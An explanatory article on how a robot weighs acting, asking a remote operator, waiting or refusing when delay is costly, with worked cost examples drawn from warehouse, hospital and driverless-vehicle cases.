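# When a robot should ask a person and when it should act, if waiting has a cost

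## The choice between acting, asking and waiting

A robot, or embodied agent, is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under its own control, such as a warehouse carrier, a walking inspection robot or a driverless car. All robots sometimes meet an exception, a situation that their normal procedure does not resolve, such as a failed grasp or a blocked path. The companies that run them often keep people on call, on site or at a remote desk, and escalation means passing the decision to one of these people. A person can often make sense of an unusual scene that the robot cannot interpret. But people take time to answer, and while the robot stands still, it and its load continue to take up space on the floor or road.

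Suppose a robot is moving chilled goods through a warehouse and finds an unexpected object in its path. It plans to make a tight turn around the object and estimates a 0.10 probability that this is the wrong action. A wrong action loses 400 dollars. A remote operator looking at the same scene would choose wrongly with probability 0.01. Each question costs 1 dollar of the operator's attention, and an answer takes 3 minutes on average. Waiting costs 2 dollars a minute in a side bay and 20 dollars a minute in a main aisle, where other traffic queues behind the robot. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

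### The options

It is tempting to treat this as a choice between two things, acting and asking. The robot has at least six options:

- Act at once, on its own estimate.
- Ask the operator and stand still until a usable answer arrives.
- Ask, and meanwhile do something useful that does not depend on the answer, such as backing up to let a forklift through.
- Gather more information first, for instance by looking at the object from another angle.
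- Move to a holding state, a physical condition in which waiting does less harm. Here that could mean driving to the side bay.
- Refuse the task, take the goods back to the cold store and report the delivery as not done.

A robot can combine several of these options, and doing so can change the order in which it should try them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analysed a software agent that lacks one piece of information. The information may or may not be in the agent's records, and the person who could supply it is available only some of the time. In their model, having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner, because the agent can work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches the records. In one numerical example, adding a single unit of other work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and raises the probability that the person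 ends up answering from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent may also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. These results are mathematical and concern software agents. A carrier robot with one load and one blocked route may have little other useful work within reach, in which case this reason for asking early largely disappears.

Gathering information deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a robot's own sensors may already hold the answer. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that dropped objects for known reasons: a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. The best classifier using camera images identified the right reason about 55 per cent of the time, while one using the forces at the wrist and gripper did so 99 per cent of the time. Pathak and Krishna point out that part of the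 gap follows from the design, because the simulator did not show weight or friction in the images. Still, a robot does not need to interrupt a person to learn something its force sensor has already recorded.

The last two options matter most when nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The company was describing how the trucks are designed to behave, and it attached no record of how often this happens.

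### Expected cost, response time and the threshold

The robot can compare its options by their expected cost, which is the average loss over many occasions of the same kind. To calculate it, the robot multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Acting at once has an expected cost of 0.10 × 400, or 40 dollars, wherever the robot stands. Asking and waiting in the side bay costs 11 dollars: 1 for the question, 6 for three minutes of delay and 4 for the operator's chance of error. In the main aisle, the delay alone costs 60 dollars and the total is 65.

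The robot should ask in the side bay and act in the main aisle, even though it is equally uncertain about the manoeuvre in both places.

The escalation threshold is the estimated chance of error above which the robot asks. In the side bay, the threshold is 2.75 per cent, where acting and asking cost the same, because 2.75 per cent of 400 dollars is 11 dollars. In the main aisle, it is 16.25 per cent. A robot that estimates a 10 per cent chance of error should therefore ask in the side bay and act in the main aisle. A single threshold for the whole building would lead to the wrong choice in one of the two places whenever a robot's estimate fell between 2.75 and 16.25 per cent.

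The threshold for asking depends on the stakes, the quality of the help and the penalty for asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives this for software agents that can hand a task to a stronger one. Handing the task over is worthwhile more often when the helper is reliable, errors are serious and the penalty for escalating is small. Pathak and Krishna's simulated robot illustrates how much the penalty for asking can move the threshold by itself. In their simulation, a wrong repair carried ten times the penalty of a right one, and the human answered correctly 80 per cent of the time. When a question carried the same penalty as one retry, it was worth asking whenever the robot's chance of error exceeded about 18 per cent. The threshold rose to 41 per cent at three retries and 76 per cent at six, and at ten the robot should never ask. This penalty was a fixed amount for interrupting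 somebody and did not include waiting time. In physical work, waiting often accounts for most of the penalty, as it does in the main aisle.

The robot can't know in advance what waiting will cost, because it doesn't know the response time T, which is the time from the question to a usable answer. It needs a probability distribution over T, which describes how likely each length of wait is, because the average alone doesn't show how often long delays occur. With an average of three minutes, every answer might take three minutes, or four out of five might take one minute and the fifth eleven. If delay costs a steady 2 dollars a minute, both cases have the same expected cost. But if the goods spoil after ten minutes, one load in five is ruined in the second case and none in the first.

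Measurements on a physical robot suggest that T can vary widely. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had twenty people supervise a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot as it explored outdoors, while they also checked the robot's object detections on a screen. When a fixed rule triggered the alerts, the robot took 14.0 seconds on average to get going again after an alert, with a standard deviation of 11.9 seconds. This time depends on the quality of the person's help as well as how quickly they reacted, so it is not a clean measure of T. The simulation that preceded the trial provides no estimate of T, because the simulated users answered immediately. Figures that companies publish can also mislead. In a letter to Senator Markey, the driverless-shuttle company May Mobility put the latency between vehicle and support centre at 100 to 140 milliseconds,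 but this covers only the data link and excludes the time a person needs to notice the request, look at the scene and decide.

### Missed and needless escalation

A robot makes a missed escalation when it acts alone but asking would have been better, and a needless escalation when it asks but acting would have been better. In the example, acting in the side bay raises the expected cost by 29 dollars (from 11 to 40), and asking in the main aisle raises it by 25 (from 40 to 65). Both labels depend on what the robot could estimate beforehand, so acting in the side bay is a missed escalation even in the nine cases out of ten where the robot turns out to be right.

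Missed escalations are hard to notice because there is no question on record. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, points out that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision not to escalate. According to the same paper, an agent that overrates its own accuracy acts too readily, and one that underrates it escalates too often.

Even when a robot's action is clearly wrong, the mistake may not have been a failure to ask a person. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its vehicles because they could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) does not say whether the cars had asked a person for help. If they had, the fault lies elsewhere, but if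 they had not, it may lie in the threshold for asking or in a failure to recognise the closure.

The rule "when in doubt, stop and ask" works only if stopping is harmless. It follows from a common assumption among designers that failing to ask is much worse than asking needlessly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which concerns a guard that decides which actions of a software agent need human approval, calls letting a dangerous action through catastrophic and escalating a safe one an annoyance. This is often fair for software that can sit idle without harm. But in the main aisle, a needless question does nearly as much harm as a missed one does in the side bay, and it delays people behind the robot who did not agree to wait.

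In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Any one request might have been sensible by itself, with an operator free to answer in seconds, but so many at once lengthened the wait for each other. Some answers came late and contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and after the outage it gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. It doesn't report the number of requests or the length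 of the delays, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Asking too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who makes more errors as escalations accumulate. For the robot in the side bay, asking remains the better choice until the operator's chance of error rises from 1 per cent to just over 8 per cent.

Remote operators make mistakes even in routine operation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating driverless cars that pass stopped school buses, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent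 answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. The car had been right to stop, and the wrong answer led it to drive on. We don't know what it would have done without an answer, so the case can't settle whether asking was an error, but it does show that the operator's chance of error should not be treated as zero.

Selective asking saved time in a much older experiment on a physical robot. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes how CoBot, an armless robot that guides visitors, went round a schedule of twelve meetings on one floor of a building. CoBot estimated its position from wifi signals and, when unsure, could stop and ask its companion to click the true position on a map. Without any questions, the round took 1,692 seconds. The most eager of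 four asking rules had CoBot ask if its position estimate was vague or if the candidate positions called for different next moves. It led to 62 questions, and the round took 2,015 seconds. The strictest rule required both conditions. It led to 8 questions and a time of 1,653 seconds, and was the only one of the four rules that was faster than not asking at all. In a long corridor, the strictest rule never triggered a question, because CoBot would have kept going from any of the candidate positions.

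Asking for help saved CoBot only 39 seconds, and that depended on the visitor walking beside it, so that each question took only about 8 seconds. If each answer had taken three minutes, the 8 questions would have added 24 minutes, and CoBot would have been much faster alone.

Jiang and colleagues found something similar in their trial with Spot. The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. It produced 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session, fewer than half of which led to an intervention followed by measurable progress. A learned rule produced 10.7 alerts per session, 63 per cent of them successful by the same measure, and the robot explored more ground. A busy person may have ignored some useful alerts, so the success rate is only a rough guide to how many were needless.

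### How physical work differs from a classifier's deferral

Much of the theory behind these ideas comes from machine learning, where researchers use the term deferral for the same choice. A program that classifies cases gives some of them to a person instead of using its own output. For example, a program that reads X-ray images can defer a doubtful one to a radiologist. The delay may harm the patient, but the image, the question and the possible answers stay the same.

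An operator answers a robot's question from a picture of the scene, and the scene can change before the robot acts. While the operator is reading the message, the object in the aisle may roll, a colleague may pick it up, or a second robot may pull in behind and block the way back. Instructions given face to face can also go out of date. Waymo's second recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which, as Claims Journal reported, a car was following a police officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The robot's presence also changes the scene, since a waiting robot can block the way for others, while a deferred X-ray does not block the corridor for other patients.

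The choice also depends on whether a mistake can be undone, because that affects the size of the loss. A wrong label can often be corrected before anyone relies on it, while a toppled stack of glass stays broken. Suppose the worst result of a wrong turn in the side bay were having to back out and try again, at a cost of 20 dollars instead of 400. With the same 10 per cent doubt that made asking the better choice before, acting would now have an expected cost of 2 dollars and asking a little over 7, so the robot should try. When a failed attempt leaves things as they were, trying is also a way for the robot to find out whether it was right.

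Waiting can be as irreversible as acting. Pathak and Krishna note that asking a question may change whether the physical state is still recoverable, and Jiang and colleagues warn that asking too late can lead to a failure nobody can repair. Once the chilled goods have warmed past their limit, a correct answer about how to steer round the object is of little use.

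## The cost of waiting in spoilage, blocked aisles and hazards

The delay cost, W(t), is the total loss from leaving a decision unmade for time t. It counts only what the wait adds, so it excludes any lateness that would have happened anyway. In the chilled-goods example, waiting cost a fixed number of dollars a minute. The cost is also linear when a worker paid by the hour stands idle. Other costs accelerate, so each extra minute costs more than the last. A deadline cost stays near zero until a certain moment and then jumps.

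The shape of the cost function matters because the response time is uncertain. The table applies three invented cost functions to the steady and uneven response times from the earlier example, which both average three minutes.

| Shape | W(t) in dollars, t in minutes | Always 3 minutes | 1 or 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20t | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerating | 6.67t² | 60 | 167 |
| Deadline | 300 once t passes 10 | 0 | 60 |

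If the cost grows as the square of the wait, the expected cost depends on the average squared wait, which equals the square of the mean wait plus the variance. This average is 9 for the steady operator and 25 for the uneven one. If there is a deadline, the expected cost depends on the chance that the answer comes too late. A company that records only its average response time can therefore estimate a linear cost, but not a quadratic cost or the cost of missing a deadline.

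### Spoilage

Chilled food deteriorates at any temperature, and faster when it is warmer. Food scientists often summarise this with a number called Q10, the factor by which deterioration speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. If Q10 is 2, food ages twice as fast at 14°C as at 4°C, and four times as fast at 24°C. *Long Shelf-Life Ready-to-Eat Plant-Based Whole Hard-Boiled Eggs* gives the relation between two temperatures T1 and T2 as:

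Shelf life at T2 = shelf life at T1 × Q10^((T1 − T2)/10)

Q10 is a shortcut for the Arrhenius equation, k = k₀e^(−Ea/RT), where k is the rate of deterioration, T the temperature in kelvin, R the gas constant and k₀ a constant for the product. Ea is the activation energy, and a larger Ea means the product is more sensitive to warming. Over a narrow range such as 4 to 12°C, a simple exponential is enough. *Primary Shelf-Life Assessment of Fresh Vegan Spinach Potato-Based Pasta (Gnocchi)* models shelf life as t₀e^(−bT), with T now in degrees Celsius, so Q10 equals e^(10b). A laboratory can find b by storing samples at several temperatures and recording when each one fails. For untested products, a Chinese standard cited in *Enhancing Stability of Vitamin-Fortified Protein Beverages* uses a default Q10 of 2 for most foods.

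Suppose a load worth 5,000 dollars keeps for ten days at 4°C, has a Q10 of 2, and loses value in proportion to the shelf life it uses up. The robot carrying it waits for 30 minutes on a loading dock at 24°C. If the food warmed to 24°C immediately, it would use up 120 minutes of shelf life instead of 30. The extra 90 minutes are about 0.6 per cent of the ten days, so the load would lose about 31 dollars in value, or roughly 1 dollar for each minute of waiting. With a Q10 of 3, the loss would be about 2.80 dollars a minute.

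A pallet of food warms gradually. If it warms by 0.2°C a minute, a 30-minute wait takes about 7 extra minutes off its shelf life, worth $2.50. An hour takes off about 34 extra minutes, worth $11.70, so doubling the wait makes the loss nearly five times as large. The loss from the first few minutes of warming is so small that it will rarely change whether the robot should ask.

A load's storage history can affect spoilage more than the present wait. *Continuous Monitoring of Shelf Lives of Materials by Application of Data Loggers* models a vaccine whose shelf life ends when its infectious titre, a measure of active virus, has changed by 5 per cent. After three years between 2 and 8°C, the titre has changed by about 3.6 per cent, and the vaccine then reaches its limit in 15 days at New Delhi's outdoor temperatures in March. For fruit, *Building a physics-based virtual refrigerated container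 filled with fruit in ventilated packaging* calculates the remaining time as (1/k) × ln(A/20), where A is the present quality in per cent and 20 per cent is the level at which the fruit counts as lost. By this formula, fruit at 40 per cent has half as long left as fruit at 80 per cent in the same room. A robot without a temperature record for its load can't tell which of the two it is carrying.

Safety rules can turn this gradual decline into a deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Food Code 2022*, a set of model rules for restaurants and shops, allows staff to keep certain food out of temperature control for up to four hours if it starts at 5°C or below. Within that time they must serve it or throw it away. The limit is six hours if the food never gets warmer than 21°C. The owner's loss jumps when the time runs out because the food must be thrown away, even though bacteria don't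 suddenly multiply at that point.

The time limit runs from when the food leaves the refrigerator, not from when the robot asks its question. A three-minute wait does no harm when the food has been out for one hour, but at three hours and 58 minutes it takes the tray past the four-hour limit and the food has to be thrown out. Staff may use the six-hour limit instead if they monitor the temperature and can show that the warmest part of the food stayed at or below 21°C.

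### Blocked aisles

At Greenville Memorial Hospital in South Carolina, driverless carts carry surgical supplies along corridors where they may not overtake. If one stops, the carts behind it stop too. *Simulation-Optimization of Automated Material Handling Systems in a Healthcare Facility* (Bhosekar, Işık and colleagues, 2020) analyses 50 days of records from these carts. On the route that clean carts take to the operating floor, trips averaged 5.33 minutes between noon and 3 pm, and 8.94 minutes between 3 and 7 pm, when most of the carts move. These averages include queues for a lift but exclude breakdowns, so they measure general congestion, not the effect of one stopped cart.

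Delays at the hospital also spread beyond the corridor. Dirty carts stuck in traffic left the washing machines idle, which led to a shortage of clean carts and more late deliveries. Here too the gradual delay ran into a deadline, because the hospital paid overtime if the clean carts had not all arrived by 7 pm.

A robot can delay others that are far away. Fleet software often fixes the order in which robots pass through each crossing, so a robot that is late for its turn delays the next one, which may then be late for its own next crossing. In *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025) calculate the slack at each crossing, meaning how long one robot can be late before another has to wait. A robot due to clear a crossing 15 seconds before the next robot needs it can stand still for 15 seconds without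 delaying the next one.

Zahrádka and colleagues ran 1,300 experiments with 5 to 25 simulated robots, in which an obstacle blocked one robot's path for seven seconds. The software looked for a new plan if any other robot faced a wait more than two seconds longer than planned. This happened in only about a third of the experiments, and on average the new plan recovered 27 per cent of the lost time. The researchers also built a fleet of seven real robots to check that the software worked. The simulations suggest that short waits often barely delay the rest of a fleet.

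Once the slack is gone, total delay grows faster and faster. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Benefits Analysis for the Georgia Department of Transportation NaviGAtor Program* derives the formula for road traffic, and the same arithmetic works for robots. Suppose a stopped robot completely blocks an aisle for three minutes. If four robots arrive each minute, twelve queue up. The clear aisle can take six a minute, so when it reopens the queue shrinks by two a minute and takes another six minutes to disappear. On a graph, the queue's length over time forms a triangle 12 robots high and nine minutes wide. The area of the triangle is the total delay, ½ × 12 × 9 = 54 robot-minutes.

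If the blockage lasts six minutes, the triangle is twice as high and twice as wide, and the delay is 216 robot-minutes. For a complete blockage of t minutes, with l arrivals a minute and a capacity of m, the formula is:

Total delay = ½ × t² × l × m / (m − l)

Because of the term m − l, a blockage causes much more delay in a busy aisle. With five arrivals a minute instead of four, the three-minute blockage causes 135 robot-minutes of delay. The formula assumes that no robot can take another route and that the queue has room to grow. The delay is smaller if robots can go round, and larger if the queue runs out of room. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Zuylen, in *Stochastic Incident Duration*, found that once a queue of cars reaches back past a junction, the delay grows even faster than the square of the duration, because the queue also blocks traffic heading elsewhere. Cross-aisles in a warehouse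 may be only a few robot lengths apart, so this could happen early. Using data on blockages of Dutch motorways, they also calculated that planning with the average duration underestimates the average delay by 24 per cent.

How the rest of the fleet reacts can matter more than the blockage itself. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) simulated 15 robots on a grid where a small area suddenly became unusable. Stopping the whole fleet lost about 175 jobs, while stopping only the robots whose routes led into the area lost 10 to 16. Sending robots around the area lost almost none, but the planner had to keep them so far apart to guarantee they would not collide that the fleet finished only 38 to 74 jobs in the whole run, compared with about 210 when only the affected robots stopped. The blockage never clears in this model, so a wait of a few minutes would do far less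 harm under any of these policies. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) considers robots that pause temporarily, and argues for repairing the schedule locally rather than halting every robot or planning again from scratch.

A crowded fleet may have little room for even one stopped robot. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) describes a simulated warehouse where throughput rises as robots are added, until congestion causes more congestion and throughput falls to zero. The number of robots a warehouse can handle depends partly on its traffic rules. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reviews simulations in which throughput under one strategy fell sharply beyond about five to seven vehicles, while another strategy worked better in heavy traffic.

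Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated a warehouse with more than 3,000 robots and repeated each setting 96 times. When the warehouse was near its limit, some runs kept full throughput and others collapsed almost completely. Hardly any fell in between, so the average throughput describes few of the actual runs. They varied the number of robots but did not test what happens when one robot stops. The idea that one waiting robot can set off a collapse is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one for a site running near its limit.

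### Hazards

A robot that waits can also leave people exposed to danger, such as a spill it has found, a load it is holding overhead or an exit it is blocking. The cost per minute is the number of people exposed each minute, times the chance that each is hurt, times the cost of an injury. If two people a minute walk past a spill, one in 20,000 of them falls badly, and a bad fall costs $50,000, then waiting costs $5 a minute.

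If the hazard rate stays constant, the expected harm grows linearly over a short wait, but the rate often changes. More people pass a spill when a shift ends, and a motor holding up a heavy load may overheat, making the load more likely to fall with every minute.

A blocked exit rarely causes any loss. Suppose the chance that people urgently need it is one in 10 million per minute, and that the loss would then be 20 million dollars. The expected cost is 2 dollars a minute, the same as waiting in the side bay in the earlier example. Now suppose that robots at a large site block exits for a total of 30,000 minutes a year. The expected loss is 60,000 dollars a year, but the chance that a year's records contain such a disaster is only 0.3 per cent. In nearly every year, the records will contain no loss from blocked exits, and a robot that learns its costs from them will wrongly treat blocking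 an exit as free.

Rare and severe harms therefore need an estimate from outside the robot's own records, such as accident statistics or a fire-safety assessment. It helps to estimate the rate and the severity separately, and to show both alongside their product. A certain loss of 2 dollars and a tiny chance of several deaths can have the same average, but many people would not accept one in place of the other, especially people who might need a blocked exit. A site can instead forbid robots from waiting in front of exits, whatever the benefit of asking.

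### Who pays, and how precisely the cost must be known

Spoilage loses money for the owner of the goods, a blocked aisle delays other robots and workers, and a hazard mostly endangers passers-by. A robot whose software counts only the lateness of its own delivery will ask too readily in busy places, where waiting mostly harms others. Driverless taxis that block a street while they wait create the same problem for other road users.

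Adding robots can help one group at the expense of another. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots and human porters who share lifts. With two lifts, adding two robots reduced the share of late work by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the robots and porters also competed for the lifts. In *Optimization of Waiting Time in H-R Coordination*, Someshwar and Kerner (2017) give separate weights to a worker's waiting time and a robot's wasted trips. In their model, a robot returns to a handover point at fixed intervals, and a worker who misses it waits for the next visit. Whoever sets the weights is therefore also deciding whose time to protect, because giving more weight to the worker's time means the robot should come more often, even though more of its visits are wasted.

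A company can measure congestion by comparing actual travel times with those in an empty building. Amazon's *DeepFleet* (2025) uses the difference between actual travel time and the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other, divided by the actual time. A trip that takes five minutes instead of four has a congestion delay of 20 per cent. Tracing a delay to a particular stop requires more detailed records. *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics* (Klein and Jeong, 2026) provides nine shifts of data from a real robot in a laboratory, including when each job was due, when each step started and finished, and when the robot reported that it was stuck. An analyst can use such records to check whether a job was late because of an obstruction, a long wait at a station or a stop to recharge. The data contain no congestion between robots because there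 was only one robot.

If nobody has measured the cost of waiting, a break-even calculation may be enough. In the warehouse example, with a 10 per cent chance of error, acting costs 40 dollars, and the question and the operator's possible mistake together cost 5. Asking is better if the wait costs less than 35 dollars, or about 12 dollars a minute for a three-minute wait. If managers believe that waiting in some spot costs between 1 and 6 dollars a minute, the robot should ask there, and they don't need a more precise estimate. If their estimate is between 5 and 25 dollars, the cost is worth measuring, and until then the robot can lower it by moving out of the way before it asks.

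A single average rate of delay per minute can be misleading even when it is based on good measurements. WSDOT, the highways agency of Washington State, reports that an average incident on the Seattle area's freeways in 2006 caused 576 vehicle-minutes of delay for each minute it lasted, plus 814 for each minute it closed a lane. Another common rule of thumb is that each minute of a blocked lane adds four minutes of delay in congested periods, though National Academies Press describes this as very imprecise. Such rates are useful for estimating yearly totals. But in the aisle with four arrivals a minute, a three-minute blockage causes 18 robot-minutes of delay for each minute it lasts. Applying that rate to a one-minute blockage gives 18 robot-minutes instead of the true 6, and applying it to a ten-minute blockage gives 180 instead of 600.

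An error of this kind changes what the robot does. Suppose the robot in the main aisle assumes that waiting costs a steady 20 dollars a minute, but the true cost follows the accelerating curve in the table. The operator usually answers in one minute, but one time in five takes eleven, and the robot blocks the aisle until the answer comes. Asking therefore costs 172 dollars on average, and the robot should ask only when its chance of error is above 43 per cent. Instead, it keeps to the earlier threshold of about 16 per cent, so with a 30 per cent chance of error it will ask, even though the expected loss it avoids is only 120 dollars.

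## When an answer is worth the wait

A robot that spends 172 dollars on asking to avoid a 120-dollar loss has paid more than the answer was worth. *Information Value Theory* (1966), by the decision theorist Ronald Howard, shows how to put a price on an answer. In his example, a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder could pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid.

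Suppose the work would cost the company 100,000 dollars, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 120,000 or 160,000. Bidding just under 120,000 is sure to earn 20,000. Bidding just under 160,000 earns 60,000 half the time, or 30,000 on average, so it is the better bid without the spy. With the spy's report, the company can always bid just under its rival and earn 40,000 on average. The report is worth the difference, 10,000 dollars, and the company should pay no more than that. If the company would have made the same bid whatever the spy reported, the report would be worth nothing.

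### The rule for asking

A robot can calculate the value of an operator's answer in the same way. Let p be the probability that the robot would choose wrongly, p_h the probability that the operator would, and L the loss from a wrong action. The robot's expected loss is pL if it acts alone and p_hL if it follows the operator's answer, so the answer is worth (p − p_h)L. For the robot with the chilled goods, that is 0.09 × $400, or $36.

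To get the answer, the robot pays c for the question plus E[W(T)], the delay cost averaged over all the response times that might occur. It should ask if:

(p − p_h)L > c + E[W(T)]

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the escalation threshold, p*:

p* = p_h + (c + E[W(T)]) / L

For the chilled goods, the formula gives the same thresholds as before, 0.01 + 7/400 = 0.0275 in the side bay and 0.01 + 61/400 = 0.1625 in the main aisle.

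The formula also shows that choosing wrongly between acting and asking costs L times the distance between p and p*. A robot that misjudges its chance of error by a percentage point or two near the threshold loses a few dollars, but the same misjudgement is serious if L is a million dollars.

Some waits do so much harm that the robot shouldn't ask, however unsure it is. If the robot has only two possible actions and a mistake is equally bad either way, p can't exceed 0.5, because the robot would switch to the other action. If the average wait in the main aisle is longer than 9.75 minutes, p* exceeds 0.5 and the robot should never ask.

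### Averaging over response times

If the delay cost rises faster the longer the robot waits, the threshold also depends on how widely response times vary. Let the delay cost be W(t) = 2t + t², and suppose response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three minutes. The chance of getting an answer in the next minute is then the same however long the robot has already waited. Most answers come quickly, but about one in twenty takes more than nine minutes.

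For an exponential distribution, the average of t² is twice the square of the mean, which is 18 here, so the expected delay cost is 2 × 3 + 18 = 24 dollars. Inserting the mean wait into the formula gives only 2 × 3 + 3² = 15 dollars. The correct threshold for asking is 0.01 + 25/400 = 0.0725, while the mean wait would give 0.05. A robot with a 6 per cent chance of error would ask if it used the lower threshold, at an expected cost of 29 dollars, when acting would have an expected cost of 24.

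Few companies publish response times, so it is hard to say how realistic the exponential distribution is. Its standard deviation equals its mean, while in the trial with Spot, Jiang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 85 per cent of the mean for the time the robot took to get going after an alert. With the same relative spread and a mean of three minutes, the expected delay cost would be about 21.50 dollars, much closer to 24 than to 15.

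### Unequal losses and the option of doing nothing

The rule so far assumes that every mistake is equally bad. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a case where some mistakes are worse than others. LookOut, a Microsoft program, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option two utilities, which are numbers for how good the outcome is, one for a user who wants the scheduling service and one for a user who doesn't.

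The expected utility of acting, asking, or doing nothing changes linearly with the probability that the user wants help. Asking a user who wants nothing is usually less annoying than opening an unwanted calendar, but asking a user who does want help is slower than just helping. Asking therefore has the highest expected utility at intermediate probabilities, between two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

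LookOut was office software, but a robot that can refuse a task faces the same three-way choice. Suppose the robot's only alternative to the tight turn is to take the chilled goods back to the cold store, which costs 100 dollars. The turn loses 400 dollars if the gap is too narrow. Assume for now that the operator never errs. If p is the chance that the gap is too narrow, turning costs an average of 400p dollars. In the main aisle, asking costs 61 dollars, plus another 100 if the operator sends the robot back. The robot should therefore turn if p is below 20 per cent, ask if p is between 20 and 39 per cent, and go back if p is higher. In the side bay, it should ask if p is between 2 and 93 per cent. A longer wait narrows the range for asking from both ends, and in the main aisle the range disappears when the average wait reaches 3.7 minutes.

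At p = 45 per cent in the main aisle, the robot should go back without asking, although there is a 55 per cent chance that the trip is unnecessary. An unnecessary trip costs 100 dollars, so the expected loss from going back is 55 dollars, less than the 61 dollars it costs to ask. A rule based only on the chance of error would make the robot ask.

Thresholds also shift with circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a user in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, which lowers it. LookOut's users could set their own thresholds, and Horvitz points out that any such threshold implies a set of utilities. Likewise, an engineer who sets the chilled-goods robot to ask at a 10 per cent chance of error has in effect priced the wait, wherever the robot is, at 35 dollars.

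### Why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger

Some robots ask whenever they are uncertain enough. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the robot is sure and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that tries to work out what a person wants to do. It asks when its entropy exceeds the penalty for interrupting multiplied by the logarithm of the number of plausible goals. The penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily, which stops the robot from asking too often. The trigger does not depend on how bad a wrong guess would be.

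That omission can put questions in the wrong order. Suppose an object in the aisle is equally likely to be any of eight things, and the robot would steer round all of them the same way. The entropy is 3 bits, yet an answer is worth nothing. Now suppose the object is a carton that the robot plans to push aside, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains glassware worth 2,000 dollars. The entropy is only 0.29 bits, but an answer could save up to 100 dollars on average.

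*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using software assistants. The researchers' system, REVOIR, keeps a list of things the user might mean. Before asking a question, it simulates the likely answers, updates its beliefs after each one, and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the cost of the question. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences. An assistant that the researchers had trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 per cent better than an assistant that always asked. The tests used language models as users and no physical robots, so the results support the principle but don't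 show how large the gain would be in a warehouse.

### When the operator's answer is unreliable

Each percentage point in the operator's chance of error, p_h, raises the threshold p* by one percentage point. If p_h is larger than p, the formula gives the answer a negative value because it assumes that the robot always obeys. A robot that may ignore an operator less reliable than itself loses only the cost of asking.

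Operators can also fail to give a usable answer. In the simulation by Pathak and Krishna, the scripted stand-in for the human named a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time, and another 15 per cent of the time gave a reply such as "hard to say from here". After an unhelpful reply, the robot has paid for the wait and must still rely on itself. If v is the probability of this, the threshold becomes:

p* = (p_h + (c + E[W(T)]) / L) / (1 − v)

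With v at 15 per cent, the threshold rises from 2.75 to 3.2 per cent in the side bay, and from 16.25 to 19 per cent in the main aisle. Answers that arrive after the scene has changed also count towards v, since they too leave the robot to decide alone.

The robot's software can also misinterpret a correct answer. Pathak and Krishna rephrased the human's replies in everyday language, using "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" to describe a slippery surface, for example. One model's accuracy after asking fell from 79 to 54 per cent, and another's from 77 to 48, while two others hardly changed. The p_h in the rule should therefore be the chance that the robot does the wrong thing after asking. A company that tests only whether its operators know the answer will set the threshold too low.

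### When a mistake can be undone

Suppose a failed turn costs only u dollars to reverse, and the robot can then ask. Let C be the cost of the question and the wait together, and leave operator mistakes aside. Asking first costs C. Trying first costs p × (u + C), because the robot pays only if the attempt fails. It should ask first if:

p > C / (C + u)

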